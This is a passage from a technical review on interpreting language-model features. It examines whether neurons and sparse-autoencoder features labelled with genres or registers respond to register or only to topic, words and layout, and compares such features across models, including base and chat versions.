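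## Do the features track genre, or only topic, vocabulary and layout?

For most known features, the evidence doesn't show whether they track genre or only topic, vocabulary and layout. Researchers have tested whether a probe follows layout, and whether inserting a few words is enough to activate a feature. No published study seems to have tested a feature labelled as genre or register against all three together.

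Take a feature with the label "legal text", which is most active on court opinions. It might respond to legal subject matter, to a few common legal words, to numbered headings, or to the register of legal prose as a whole. All four explanations predict that the feature will be active on court opinions, so testing it on more of them won't help. Altered texts can separate the explanations, because each one predicts a different pattern:

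| Text | Legal subject matter | A few legal words | Layout | Legal register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual forum post about a court case | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Chess club rules in legal prose, without headings | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Court opinion without its commonest legal words | Active | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Court opinion without headings or numbering | Active | Active | Inactive | Active |
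| Recipe with "pursuant" and "herein" added | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Recipe in numbered clauses | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

Real features are probably messier than this, and one feature could respond to a mixture of all four.

### Base rates and easy comparisons

How good a feature looks also depends on how common the text type is in the test set. Suppose a feature is active on 95% of patents and 1% of other texts. If a share $\pi$ of all texts are patents, the share of its activations that are correct (its precision) is

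$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi)}.$$

| Share of patents | Example | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A balanced test set | 99% | 0.97 |
| 11% | One of nine equal sources | 92% | 0.94 |
| 3.65% | Patents' weighted share of The Pile | 78% | 0.86 |
| 1% | A corpus with few patents | 49% | 0.65 |

Every row describes the same feature. In the last corpus, just over half of the texts that activate it are not patents, although a researcher who tested it on a balanced set would call it a patent feature.

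The false activations behind the 1% average can also be concentrated in one kind of text. If 1% of the corpus is patents and 2% is engineering articles, the false activations could all be on engineering articles. The feature would then be active on about half of those articles, which would suggest that it partly tracks the topic.

Gurnee and colleagues, for example, found an arXiv title neuron with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Section titles accounted for the rest.

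The test missed this because it compared title tokens with random other tokens, which are rarely in section titles. If a paper of 10,000 tokens has 15 in its title and 40 in its section titles, a neuron active on exactly those 55 has only 27% of its activations on the title. But 15 random tokens from the rest of the paper will include a section title token only about once in 17 tests, so the neuron will seem nearly perfect at detecting titles. Deliberately including section titles in the comparison would have exposed the problem.

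### Separating register from topic

To rule out topic, a researcher can check whether a feature stays active across many topics in one register and becomes inactive when the register changes but the topic doesn't.

*BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023) describes a way to test whether a genre classifier relies on topic. It uses a topic model with 25 topics. For a topic such as entertainment, the method selects the texts least related to it, in equal numbers from each genre (say, 100 argumentative texts, 100 sets of instructions and 100 news reports). It then compares a classifier trained on these texts with one trained on texts about entertainment. If the first does much worse on entertainment texts, what it learned about genre depended partly on topic.

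This is needed because genre and topic are correlated in the study's own corpus. News reports lean towards two of the 25 topics, and personal writing, such as diaries and travel blogs, leans towards another. A classifier could therefore recognise much of the personal writing by its subject.

The method would be easier to apply to a sparse feature than to a classifier, because the feature needs no training. A researcher could measure how often a "patent" feature is active on patents for drugs, engines and software, and on other writing about those subjects. The Pile allows some rough comparisons. A feature for academic prose should be active on both its biomedical articles and its philosophy papers, while a feature for biomedicine should be much less active on the philosophy papers than on the articles. Nobody seems to have published such a breakdown for a feature with a genre or register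 label.

### Separating register from a few words

One check is to compare activations on the same word in different kinds of text. The Go neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found is active on "return" only in Go code, so it can't be responding to that word alone. It could still depend on a few earlier words.

The opposite check is to put the words that most activate a feature into a kind of text it doesn't usually respond to. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale. They were looking for reasoning features, and their candidates were features more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text from The Pile. These are also two different kinds of writing, so the candidates could equally be text-type features.

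They took the 100 features with the largest difference in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activate it most and inserted a few of them into passages from The Pile. They measured the rise in activation with Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{inserted}} - \bar{a}_{\text{original}}}{s}.$$

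By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the features showed at least a small effect. In the three main models (two versions of Gemma 3 and a DeepSeek model based on Llama), 23% to 66% showed a large one. The average effect of inserting words ranged from 0.52 to 1.47. This is about as large as the average difference between the two kinds of text, which ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main models.

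Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that hadn't activated when words were inserted. For each feature, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what it responds to, wrote passages that should activate it but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased solutions so that they no longer activated it. Gemini found counterexamples for all 248, so none qualified as a reasoning feature.

Many of these features responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", or to formal academic framing. This counts against them as reasoning features, but such phrases are typical of worked solutions and explanatory prose, so some of the features that failed could be decent register features. The paraphrase test would have to work differently for register, because a reasoning feature should stay active when the tone and vocabulary change, while a feature for formal prose should stop activating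 when someone rewrites the passage casually.

The method also favours features that respond to single words. Ma and colleagues ranked features by their highest activation anywhere in a 64-token passage, so one strong response to "Wait" counts for more than a moderate response to every token. The final test was also strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that is right most of the time could easily fail.

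Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why sparse dictionaries might favour a few words over a broad pattern. Suppose a kind of text produces one reliable signal plus many weak ones that vary from passage to passage, each along its own perpendicular direction, with one feature per direction. Under the usual penalty on total strength, the best strength for a signal of size $h$ is

$$z = \max\left(|h| - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right),$$

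with the sign of $h$ restored. Say the word "pursuant" gives a signal of size 1, and 100 other aspects of legal prose give signals of size 0.1 each. The two parts contribute equally to the squared length of the activation, since $1^2 = 100 \times 0.1^2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the dictionary keeps the first signal at a strength of 0.8 and sets all the others to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version, in which the part of the activation that survives shrinks exponentially as the same total signal spreads over more directions.

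This is worrying for register, which mostly consists of many weak cues. But the argument depends on the cues still being separate in the activations given to the dictionary. If earlier layers have already added them up into one direction for legal prose, the dictionary receives a single strong signal and can keep it. The context neurons suggest that models sometimes do this. Ma and colleagues present their model as motivation for their experiments rather than a description of real training.

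### Changing the form while keeping the content

The clearest test for layout is still Devbunova's, in which a probe classified users' requests by layout rather than tone. The probe used whole activations, so the result may be only weak evidence about sparse features. A similar test on a "legal" feature would need court opinions with their headings removed, and recipes written in numbered clauses.

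Her experiment also shows that rewritten texts need checking. When DeepSeek-V3 put the requests into benchmark layout, it sometimes filled in the answers too. The probe labelled 55–70% of the rewritten requests as evaluations before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94–95% afterwards. If she hadn't noticed the answers, she would have underestimated the effect of layout.

Two informal posts on the discussion site LessWrong describe small, exploratory attempts at something similar with sparse features. The author has low confidence that the first post's results apply to larger models, and LessWrong's automated screening rejected that post under a rule against work that relies on language models. Both posts deserve much less weight than the other studies here, but they address the question more directly than most.

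The first, *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations*, used 70 short texts in seven categories and dictionaries of 24,576 features for GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI. Each feature was scored out of 10 for each category by counting the texts in the category that strongly activated it and subtracting the number of texts outside it that did. The best features for mathematics, Python and social media posts scored 5 to 10, while the best for formal and conversational text scored only 1 or 2. The mathematics feature was active on symbols such as "+" and "=" wherever they appeared, including in code. The Python feature was active on keywords and punctuation such as "):".

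The low scores for formal and conversational text could mean that the dictionary has no good register features. They could also come from the method, which considered only the five features with the highest peak activation in each category. It could have missed a feature that activates moderately on every word of a formal text.

The later post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, added Gemma 2 9B and used 688 texts, most of them in sets of three that express the same idea in different forms. A mathematical statement, for example, might appear in symbols, in words and in ordinary prose. The author compared the specialist features for each form with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number in either:

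$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The average index was 0.15 for GPT-2 Small and 0.18 for Gemma 2 9B, so the specialists mostly changed when the form did. For comparison, two sets of ten features with three in common have an index of $3/17 \approx 0.18$. But when the author compared all the features, texts on the same "topic" were more alike than texts on different ones. In GPT-2 Small the average similarity was 0.50 for the same topic and 0.14 for different topics. For Gemma the post gives two sets of figures, 0.83 against 0.70 and 0.93 against 0.80, but the gap is 0.13 in both.

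The author concludes that specialist features detect syntax while the overall representation follows meaning. The claim about meaning is doubtful because the "topics" are categories such as Python, formal and conversational, which differ in text type as well as subject. The claim about syntax has a smaller problem. The three "forms" in the non-English category are Spanish, French and German, so it is not surprising that they have different features.

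### Do sparse features do better than ordinary probes?

If sparse features captured concepts more cleanly than raw activations, classifiers built on them should be more robust. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They compared ordinary probes, trained on the activations at the last token of each text, with probes that used 16 or 128 features from dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million features.

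For each task, the probe that did best on validation data was selected, first from the ordinary probes alone and then from the ordinary and sparse probes together. A sparse probe was selected on 14 tasks, but including sparse probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't help when training data was scarce, one class was rare, or some labels were wrong.

Reading only the last token might put sparse features at a disadvantage, especially for properties that appear throughout a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues instead took each feature's highest value over the whole text, the share of tasks on which sparse probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used every token.

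None of the 113 tasks tests for register. The closest are telling programming languages apart, spotting clickbait headlines, and separating human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature did fairly well on the last task, with an AUC of 0.82, but it was mostly active on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe had picked up the same difference. Neither the feature nor the probe had to detect anything about how people or chatbots write. A "legal" feature could succeed in the same way if one collection of court opinions had a distinctive ending.

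Sparse features did better in one case. The output of a feature for ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of the mismatched sentences were ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models vote on the correct labels. On the sentences where the vote differed from the dataset's label, the single feature was more accurate than an ordinary probe.

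### Do the labels hold when the wording or language changes?

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a feature that identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64 and it wasn't active at all on the French for "living room", so the label "mentions of living rooms" was accurate only for English.

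Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, studied such failures in Gemma-3-27B, using dictionaries of 16,384 features. Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations into Russian and Serbian, and added a paraphrase of each. Serbian is useful because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert between the two without changing a word.

Karne first compared the sets of features active at the end of each sentence. Averaged over all layers, their Jaccard index was 0.73 when only the alphabet changed, 0.63 for an English paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase had an index of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. So much of what these features represent does not depend on the exact wording.

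The labels were less reliable. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes". The table shows how often these features were inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
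| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The gap between the two Serbian columns can't come from meaning or wording, because the sentences are identical apart from the alphabet. Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms of text that were rarer in training, which fits the order of the columns. The comparison with English and Russian is weaker evidence, because Karne used those languages to choose the features. Karne also checked only the last token, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss.

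Karne removed labels that described form rather than content, so the study didn't test labels such as "legal and formal language". The same design could test such a label by translating a contract and a casual summary of it into several languages, then checking whether the feature activates on the contract but not the summary in each one. A feature that represents formal legal prose abstractly might pass this test, but one that depends on the word "pursuant" would fail outside English.

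### Register is partly made of words and grammar

A feature that depends on words or syntax can still represent register. Biber and Conrad's definition implies that a legal text without its typical words and structures has little left to identify it as legal prose. Ma and colleagues similarly say that reasoning and its typical phrases usually occur together and aren't opposites. Layout can also belong to a genre, since numbered clauses help make a document look like a contract.

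This reply seems right, but it doesn't apply to features that track legal topics or the space at the end of a file. It also shouldn't lead us to count every word detector as a register feature. A feature that is active only on "pursuant" responds to one cue for legal prose, whereas a register feature should combine many.

A researcher could distinguish a register feature from a word detector by removing cues gradually. Suppose a court opinion contains 20 words and constructions typical of legal prose, and someone replaces them with neutral ones, a few at a time. A word detector would stay fully active until its own word disappeared, then drop to zero. A register feature should weaken gradually, roughly regardless of which cues went first. It should also be mostly inactive on a recipe with one legal word and become more active as legal words were added. Nobody seems to have run this experiment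 on a sparse feature with a genre or register label, although it would need only a public feature dictionary and a few dozen carefully edited texts.

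## Do different models contain the same text-type features?

Models from different developers share some neurons that each respond to one kind of text, such as JavaScript code. As models grow, the neurons they share respond more to code and mathematics and less to general prose and conversation. There is less evidence about sparse features, because researchers have mostly compared features for subjects such as time, countries and emotions.

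Two models can be alike in three ways. A probe may be able to identify the same text type in both. A single neuron or feature in one model may be active on the same texts as one in the other. Or the features of both models may be arranged in the same way, so that legal text is close to patents and far from chat in each.

A small invented example shows that these can come apart. Model A has two neurons, $a_1$ for legal text and $a_2$ for code. Model B contains the same information but mixes it:

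$$b_1 = \frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b_2 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A probe on model B can recover the legal signal exactly, because $(b_1 + b_2)/\sqrt{2} = a_1$. The distance between any two texts is also the same in both models. But model B has no legal neuron. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ vary equally and independently, each of B's neurons correlates with $a_1$ at only about 0.71. If model B mixed 100 such signals equally, each neuron's correlation would be 0.1.

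Decoding the same text type from two models is the weakest of the three kinds of agreement. Researchers have done it with models as different as Pythia and Mistral-7B, but they could do it with any model that retains detailed information about the words in a passage, so it doesn't show that the two models represent the text type in the same way.

### How researchers match neurons

Researchers look for neurons that do the same job in two models by running the same text through both and checking which neurons are active at the same points in the text. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) do this for whole families of models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*.

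The first difficulty is that models divide text into tokens differently. One might split "hereinafter" into "here", "in" and "after", and another into "herein" and "after". Dravid and colleagues keep only the boundaries that both models use, which gives the spans "herein" and "after", and average each neuron's activation over the tokens in a span. They then calculate the correlation between every neuron $u$ in one model and every neuron $v$ in the other, over all $N$ spans:

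$$r_{uv} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{u_t - \mu_u}{\sigma_u} \cdot \frac{v_t - \mu_v}{\sigma_v},$$

where $\mu$ is a neuron's average activation and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. A pair counts as shared only if each neuron is the other's best match. Suppose a patent neuron in one model correlates best with a certain neuron in the other, at 0.8, but that neuron correlates at 0.9 with an engineering neuron in the first model. The patent neuron then has no partner.

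This rule can miss real agreement. Suppose patents make up 4% of a corpus, and one model has a neuron that is active on exactly those tokens, while the other has four neurons that each cover a different quarter of them. The best correlation is then about 0.49, and at most one of the four can pair with the patent neuron. If the other model spreads the signal over hundreds of neurons, there may be no match, although a probe would find patents in both models. The result also depends on the sample, since neurons for a kind of text that is rare in it have few active tokens from which to compute a correlation.

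The rule can also pair neurons that represent different things. If the second model's neuron were active on all the patents and also on engineering articles that make up another 2% of the corpus, the correlation would still be about 0.81. Even a good match doesn't show what the two neurons respond to. Two neurons that are active only on the word "pursuant" would match almost perfectly without either representing legal prose.

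Earlier work applied a stricter standard to more similar models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens from The Pile through each copy. For each neuron in one copy, they found the best correlation with a neuron in each of the other four, then averaged the four values. To test whether single neurons matched better than random mixtures of neurons, they subtracted the best correlation the neuron could reach with such mixtures.

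They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, compared with about 4% in the small one. The most common kind responded to a single word or part of a word. Others were context neurons, including one for medical text such as PubMed abstracts and many for text in languages other than English.

So even under favourable conditions, most neurons had no close counterpart. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues also found apparent duplicates within a model, including 105 neurons for the marker at the start of a sequence. If the other model has fewer such neurons, one-to-one matching can't pair them all.

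### Shared neurons in four model families

Dravid and colleagues compared four model families from different developers: Pythia, GPT-2, OPT (Meta) and Qwen2.5 (Alibaba). The models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and none had been further trained into a chat model. Each comparison paired models of similar size, such as Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, and used about 10 million tokens from The Pile.

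The number of shared neurons, $R$, grew as a power of the number of neurons per model, $x$:

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the families, and the curves fitted the counts closely. Because the exponent is below 1, larger models have more shared neurons, but these make up a smaller fraction of the total. At 0.6, doubling the number of neurons multiplies the number of shared ones by $2^{0.6} \approx 1.52$, so the fraction that is shared falls by about a quarter. The models in the study had from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that 50-fold range, an exponent of 0.6 gives about 10 times as many shared neurons, while the fraction that is shared falls by almost four-fifths.

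The matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so some pairs could be accidental. Dravid and colleagues checked this by shuffling the positions in one model's activations, so that the two models' activations no longer lined up by text. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, and the number didn't rise steadily with model size. Untrained models also produced few pairs. A looser rule, which accepts a neuron if it is among the other's several best matches, gave more pairs but similar exponents. The trend also held for neurons shared by three model families.

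The percentages in the GPT-2 study aren't comparable with these counts, because that study required a high correlation and this one requires only a mutual best match. The four families probably trained on much of the same public web text, so they may share neurons partly because of the shared data and partly because those neurons are useful for prediction in general.

### Why the shared part might shrink

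To explain the exponent, Dravid and colleagues propose a simple model of how a network divides its neurons among the properties of text it represents. They rank the properties by how much each helps prediction and assume that this importance falls with rank $r$ as $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$. Each property also has an isolation score $s_r$, which is the variance it contributes to the neuron that represents it most cleanly, divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron.

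The network has a limited total of isolation to distribute, proportional to its number of neurons $N$. It distributes this total so as to maximise

$$\sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r).$$

The logarithm means that making a blurred signal clearer is worth more than making a clear one still clearer. The best allocation is

$$s_r = \max\left[\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1,\; 0\right],$$

where $r_0$ is the rank at which isolation runs out. It grows roughly as $N^{1/\beta}$, and so does the number of properties above any fixed threshold. An observed exponent of 0.6 corresponds to $\beta \approx 1.67$.

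The model also predicts the correlation between two networks' neurons for the same property. If the property has the same score $s$ in both networks and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, the correlation is $s/(1+s)$. The table gives this correlation for an invented network before and after its number of neurons doubles, with $r_0$ starting at 1,000.

| Rank of the property | Score before | Correlation before | Score after | Correlation after |
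|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.4 | 0.98 | 91.8 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.84 |
| 900 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

Important properties have matching neurons at both sizes. The property at rank 900 has a recognisable match only in the larger network, and the one at rank 1,200 is still mostly mixed with others even there. If a match requires a score of just over 1, about 660 properties have one before the doubling and about 1,000 after it, again a factor of 1.52.

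According to this model, shared neurons should also become more selective as networks grow, while the rest stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by checking whether a neuron's output points towards a small set of tokens or weakly towards many. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the shared neurons became more selective with size, and the others stayed near zero on this measure.

That supports the model only indirectly. Nobody measured $\beta$ separately, so almost any exponent between 0 and 1 could have been made to fit. Dravid and colleagues also recovered the predicted trends in simulations, but they built the simulated activations from the model's own isolation scores. The simulations therefore show that the matching method can detect such a pattern if it exists, but they don't show that real networks allocate neurons this way.

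### Which kinds of text the shared neurons prefer

If larger networks can devote neurons to less important properties, their shared neurons should include more specialised ones. Dravid and colleagues tested this on the neurons that Pythia shares with OPT. For each neuron, they took the 20 passages from The Pile's validation set that activated it most, noted each passage's source, and grouped the sources into five categories.

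| Category | Sources | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Code | GitHub | 12.0% |
| Mathematics | DM Mathematics | 3.2% |
| Formal and scientific | arXiv, both PubMed sources, FreeLaw, patents, Stack Exchange, PhilPapers, NIH grant abstracts | 46.4% |
| General prose | Web pages, Wikipedia, books, European Parliament proceedings | 34.3% |
| Conversational | Subtitles, Ubuntu IRC, Hacker News, Enron emails | 4.2% |

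They then divided each category's share of the top passages by its share of the tokens. A result of 1 means the category appears as often as its size would suggest. Code made up 12% of the tokens, so if it supplied 24% of the top passages, its result would be 2.

As the Pythia models grew, the top passages came increasingly from code and mathematics and less from general prose and conversation. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of text, so the shift didn't come from training the larger ones on more code. The shift also appeared in Qwen2.5. As a baseline, Dravid and colleagues drew three random samples of 1,000 neurons without a partner from each model. These neurons sometimes responded more to particular categories, but this pattern stayed fairly stable as the models grew.

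The baseline rules out the simplest alternative, that all neurons in larger models shift towards code. But the decline in prose and conversation is partly arithmetic, because the categories' shares of the top passages must add up to 100%. If code rises from 1 to 2 and the others shrink in proportion, each of the others falls to about 0.86. A smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer neurons. If the number of shared neurons increased tenfold while the conversational share of their top passages halved, there could still be about five times as many shared neurons that respond most strongly to conversation.

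The result also fits the capacity model less well than it seems to. Conversation is rarer than code in The Pile, so if rarity alone determined which properties need a larger network, conversation should have gained too. But in the capacity model, a property's importance also depends on how much it helps prediction, and "code" covers many rare properties, such as the rules of individual programming languages. This could explain the difference, but Dravid and colleagues didn't measure the importance of any of these properties.

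The categories are too coarse to show whether models share a neuron for a specific text type. Court opinions, patents and Stack Exchange questions, for example, all count as formal and scientific. The mathematics category contains only generated problems in a fixed format, so a shared neuron could be responding to that format instead of to mathematics. A neuron's 20 strongest passages may also contain a single word that activates it, so a neuron that responds to a particular bracket could count towards code without being a context neuron.

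### A shared neuron for JavaScript

In a second experiment, Dravid and colleagues studied in much more detail one neuron in Pythia-6.9B that has a partner in OPT-6.7B. A language model had labelled the Pythia neuron's top passages from The Pile as JavaScript. The researchers used this neuron to pick JavaScript out of CodeSearchNet, a collection of GitHub functions in six programming languages. About 6% of the collection is JavaScript, or some 58,000 functions containing 16 million tokens.

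They averaged the neuron's activation over each function and selected the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens. They did the same with another neuron from the same layer, which a language model had labelled as JavaScript but which had no partner in OPT. Then they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on each selection and measured its *perplexity* on new JavaScript. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

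| Functions selected by | F1 for JavaScript | Perplexity on JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 6.73 |
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| JavaScript neuron without a partner | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Shared JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| The correct language labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The shared neuron detected nearly all the JavaScript. Training on the functions it selected worked as well as training on the correctly labelled functions, within the margin of error. This lowered the loss by about 0.25 bits per token compared with training on a random selection.

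The neuron without a partner was barely better than chance at finding JavaScript, yet the functions it selected helped GPT-2 more than random ones did. Dravid and colleagues' examples suggest that the neuron responds to web programming more broadly, including PHP. This may explain the result, since code that resembles JavaScript presumably helps a model predict JavaScript.

This is strong evidence that the shared neuron detects JavaScript in particular. Every text in the test was a function from GitHub, so the neuron couldn't succeed by recognising the data source or code in general. Only 6% of the tokens were JavaScript, which makes an F1 of 0.98 harder to reach than on a balanced set. But the experiment depended on knowing how much JavaScript to select, and a researcher without that number would have to choose a threshold.

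This result is weaker evidence that shared neurons are better detectors than others. Dravid and colleagues compared only one shared neuron with one unshared neuron, and a different unshared neuron might have done much better. JavaScript is also easy to detect because a few keywords and punctuation habits identify it. A similar test on legal prose could measure how well a shared neuron separates court opinions from news reports and blog posts about the same cases.

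### Comparing sparse features across models

Researchers can match sparse features by correlation too, but each comparison then depends on two dictionaries as well as two models. Bricken and colleagues compared the dictionaries of two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random starting points. For each feature in one dictionary, they found the feature in the other with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the transformers' neurons in the same way. The dictionaries therefore revealed similarities between the transformers that were harder to see in single neurons.

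The Arabic feature had a counterpart in another model. Their activations had a correlation of 0.91, but their effects on next-token predictions had a correlation of only 0.23. Both raised the probability of Arabic characters, but each also had small, seemingly random effects on thousands of other tokens. Bricken and colleagues therefore used a measure that counts only the effect on the token that actually came next. By this measure, features that were active in the same places generally helped to predict the same tokens.

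Models that share a starting design and training data are an easy test of whether features recur across models. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares two very different designs, a transformer and Mamba, which carries context forward in a running state instead of using attention. It reports that most of the features isolated with sparse autoencoders are similar in the two models. This finding concerns features in general, not text types.

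Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether whole sets of features are arranged the same way in different models. They paired each feature with its best match in the other model's dictionary, then compared the directions of the paired features using two measures that are unaffected by how each model's space is rotated.

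Representational similarity analysis calculates the distance between every two features within each dictionary and checks whether the distances have a similar order in both dictionaries. The score rises if, for example, legal text is closer to patents than to chat in both, even if the feature directions themselves have nothing in common. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the combinations of coordinates in the two spaces that correlate most strongly and averages their correlations.

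Lan and colleagues compared features from layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B with features from layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. SVCCA gave a score of 0.70, against 0.009 when they paired the features at random. The analysis of distances gave 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. The arrangements therefore have much in common, but the distances between individual features agree only loosely. Middle layers were the most similar in this comparison, between two Pythia models, and between the first and second generations of Gemma.

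Features in two models can be active on much the same tokens without having similar relations to one another. In some layers, the paired features had an average correlation of about 0.6, but the SVCCA score, which measures how similarly the features are arranged, was only about 0.03.

Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features for particular concepts. Between the two Pythia models, features for emotions scored 0.83, against 0.15 for random pairings within the group. Between the two generations of Gemma, features for time, people and nature also scored well above random, but features for countries did not clearly do so. In all six groups, the features' strongest tokens are words for a concept, such as "rage" for emotions, and none of the groups is a genre or register.

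The method Lan and colleagues used would tend to remove text-type features. They dropped pairs that were most active on punctuation, spaces or line breaks, because these lowered the scores, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their five strongest tokens. The first filter would often remove a layout feature. The second could remove a feature that is active throughout patents, because its strongest tokens might be "wherein" in one model and "embodiment" in the other. After they also removed features that shared a partner, typically 20% of the pairs were left.

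The sample was also small, with most of the Gemma comparisons using 150 web texts of up to 150 tokens each. If only one of those texts was a patent, a patent feature's correlation would depend almost entirely on that text, and any other feature active on it would look like a match. A better test would use a few hundred passages from each of several text types and skip the two filters. It would still only work for models with the same tokenizer, unless it used the alignment method that Dravid and colleagues used.

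### Base models and their chat versions

A *base* model has learned only to predict ordinary text. Developers train it further to produce a chat model, which answers users in turns. The chat model starts from the base model's weights, so the two probably share more features than unrelated models do. The chat model also has to handle a new kind of text, conversations with special markers that show who is speaking and where each turn ends.

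Lan and colleagues came close to this case when they compared the chat version of Llama 3 8B with the base version of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B. Only 7% of the feature pairs passed the filters. Those had an average correlation of 0.66 and an SVCCA score of 0.3, about as high as in the late layers of other models. The low pass rate may reflect differences between the dictionaries more than differences between the models, because one dictionary had 65,536 features and the other 32,768, and they used different activation functions. The sample was also web text, which would not activate a feature for chat markers.

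A *crosscoder* avoids the need to match two separate dictionaries. It is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for both models at once. As *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) sets out, each feature $j$ has a single strength $f_j$ on a given token but a separate direction in each model:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

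If both directions are substantial, the two models share the feature. If the base direction is close to zero, the feature seems to belong only to the chat model.

That second conclusion can be wrong, because the penalty on feature strength can erase a weak signal, as it did with the weak cues for legal prose. If a signal for conversation has size 1 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model, the dictionary may keep it only for the chat model. The feature then seems to come from chat training, although the base model already had a weak version of it.

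*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* therefore uses a ratio to measure how far a feature is present in the base model:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

Here $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ is how much the feature's chat direction helps explain the base model's activations, and $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ is how much it helps explain the chat model's. In the example, the ratio is 0.15. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the base model has it at full strength.

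Researchers also need to check whether a chat-format feature responds only to the markers around each turn. A base model may hardly ever have seen these markers, so a feature that responds only to them would look specific to the chat model, whether or not the representation of conversational language had changed. The markers are a layout cue, and Devbunova's probe, which followed layout and ignored tone, shows how easily such a cue can dominate.

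Running the same conversations with and without the markers would distinguish features for conversational register from features for the chat format. A feature that stays active without the markers and has a ratio near 1 might represent a conversational register that the base model learned from subtitles, forums and chat logs, while a feature that is active only with the markers would represent the chat format.

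Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains one on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and another on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. Each uses 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from people's conversations with chatbots. The method limits how many features are active rather than penalising their strength, which should avoid the kind of shrinkage in the example above.

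That mixture of text suits a search for shared text-type features, because a feature that separates web pages from conversations would help reconstruct both models' activations. The chat format could again mislead, though in the opposite way to the web sample. Llama and Qwen use different markers for the same roles, so if the conversations include those markers, a crosscoder could learn separate format features for each model even where both represent a user's turn in much the same way.

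## What happens to the features when the dictionary is larger, retrained or trained on other text?

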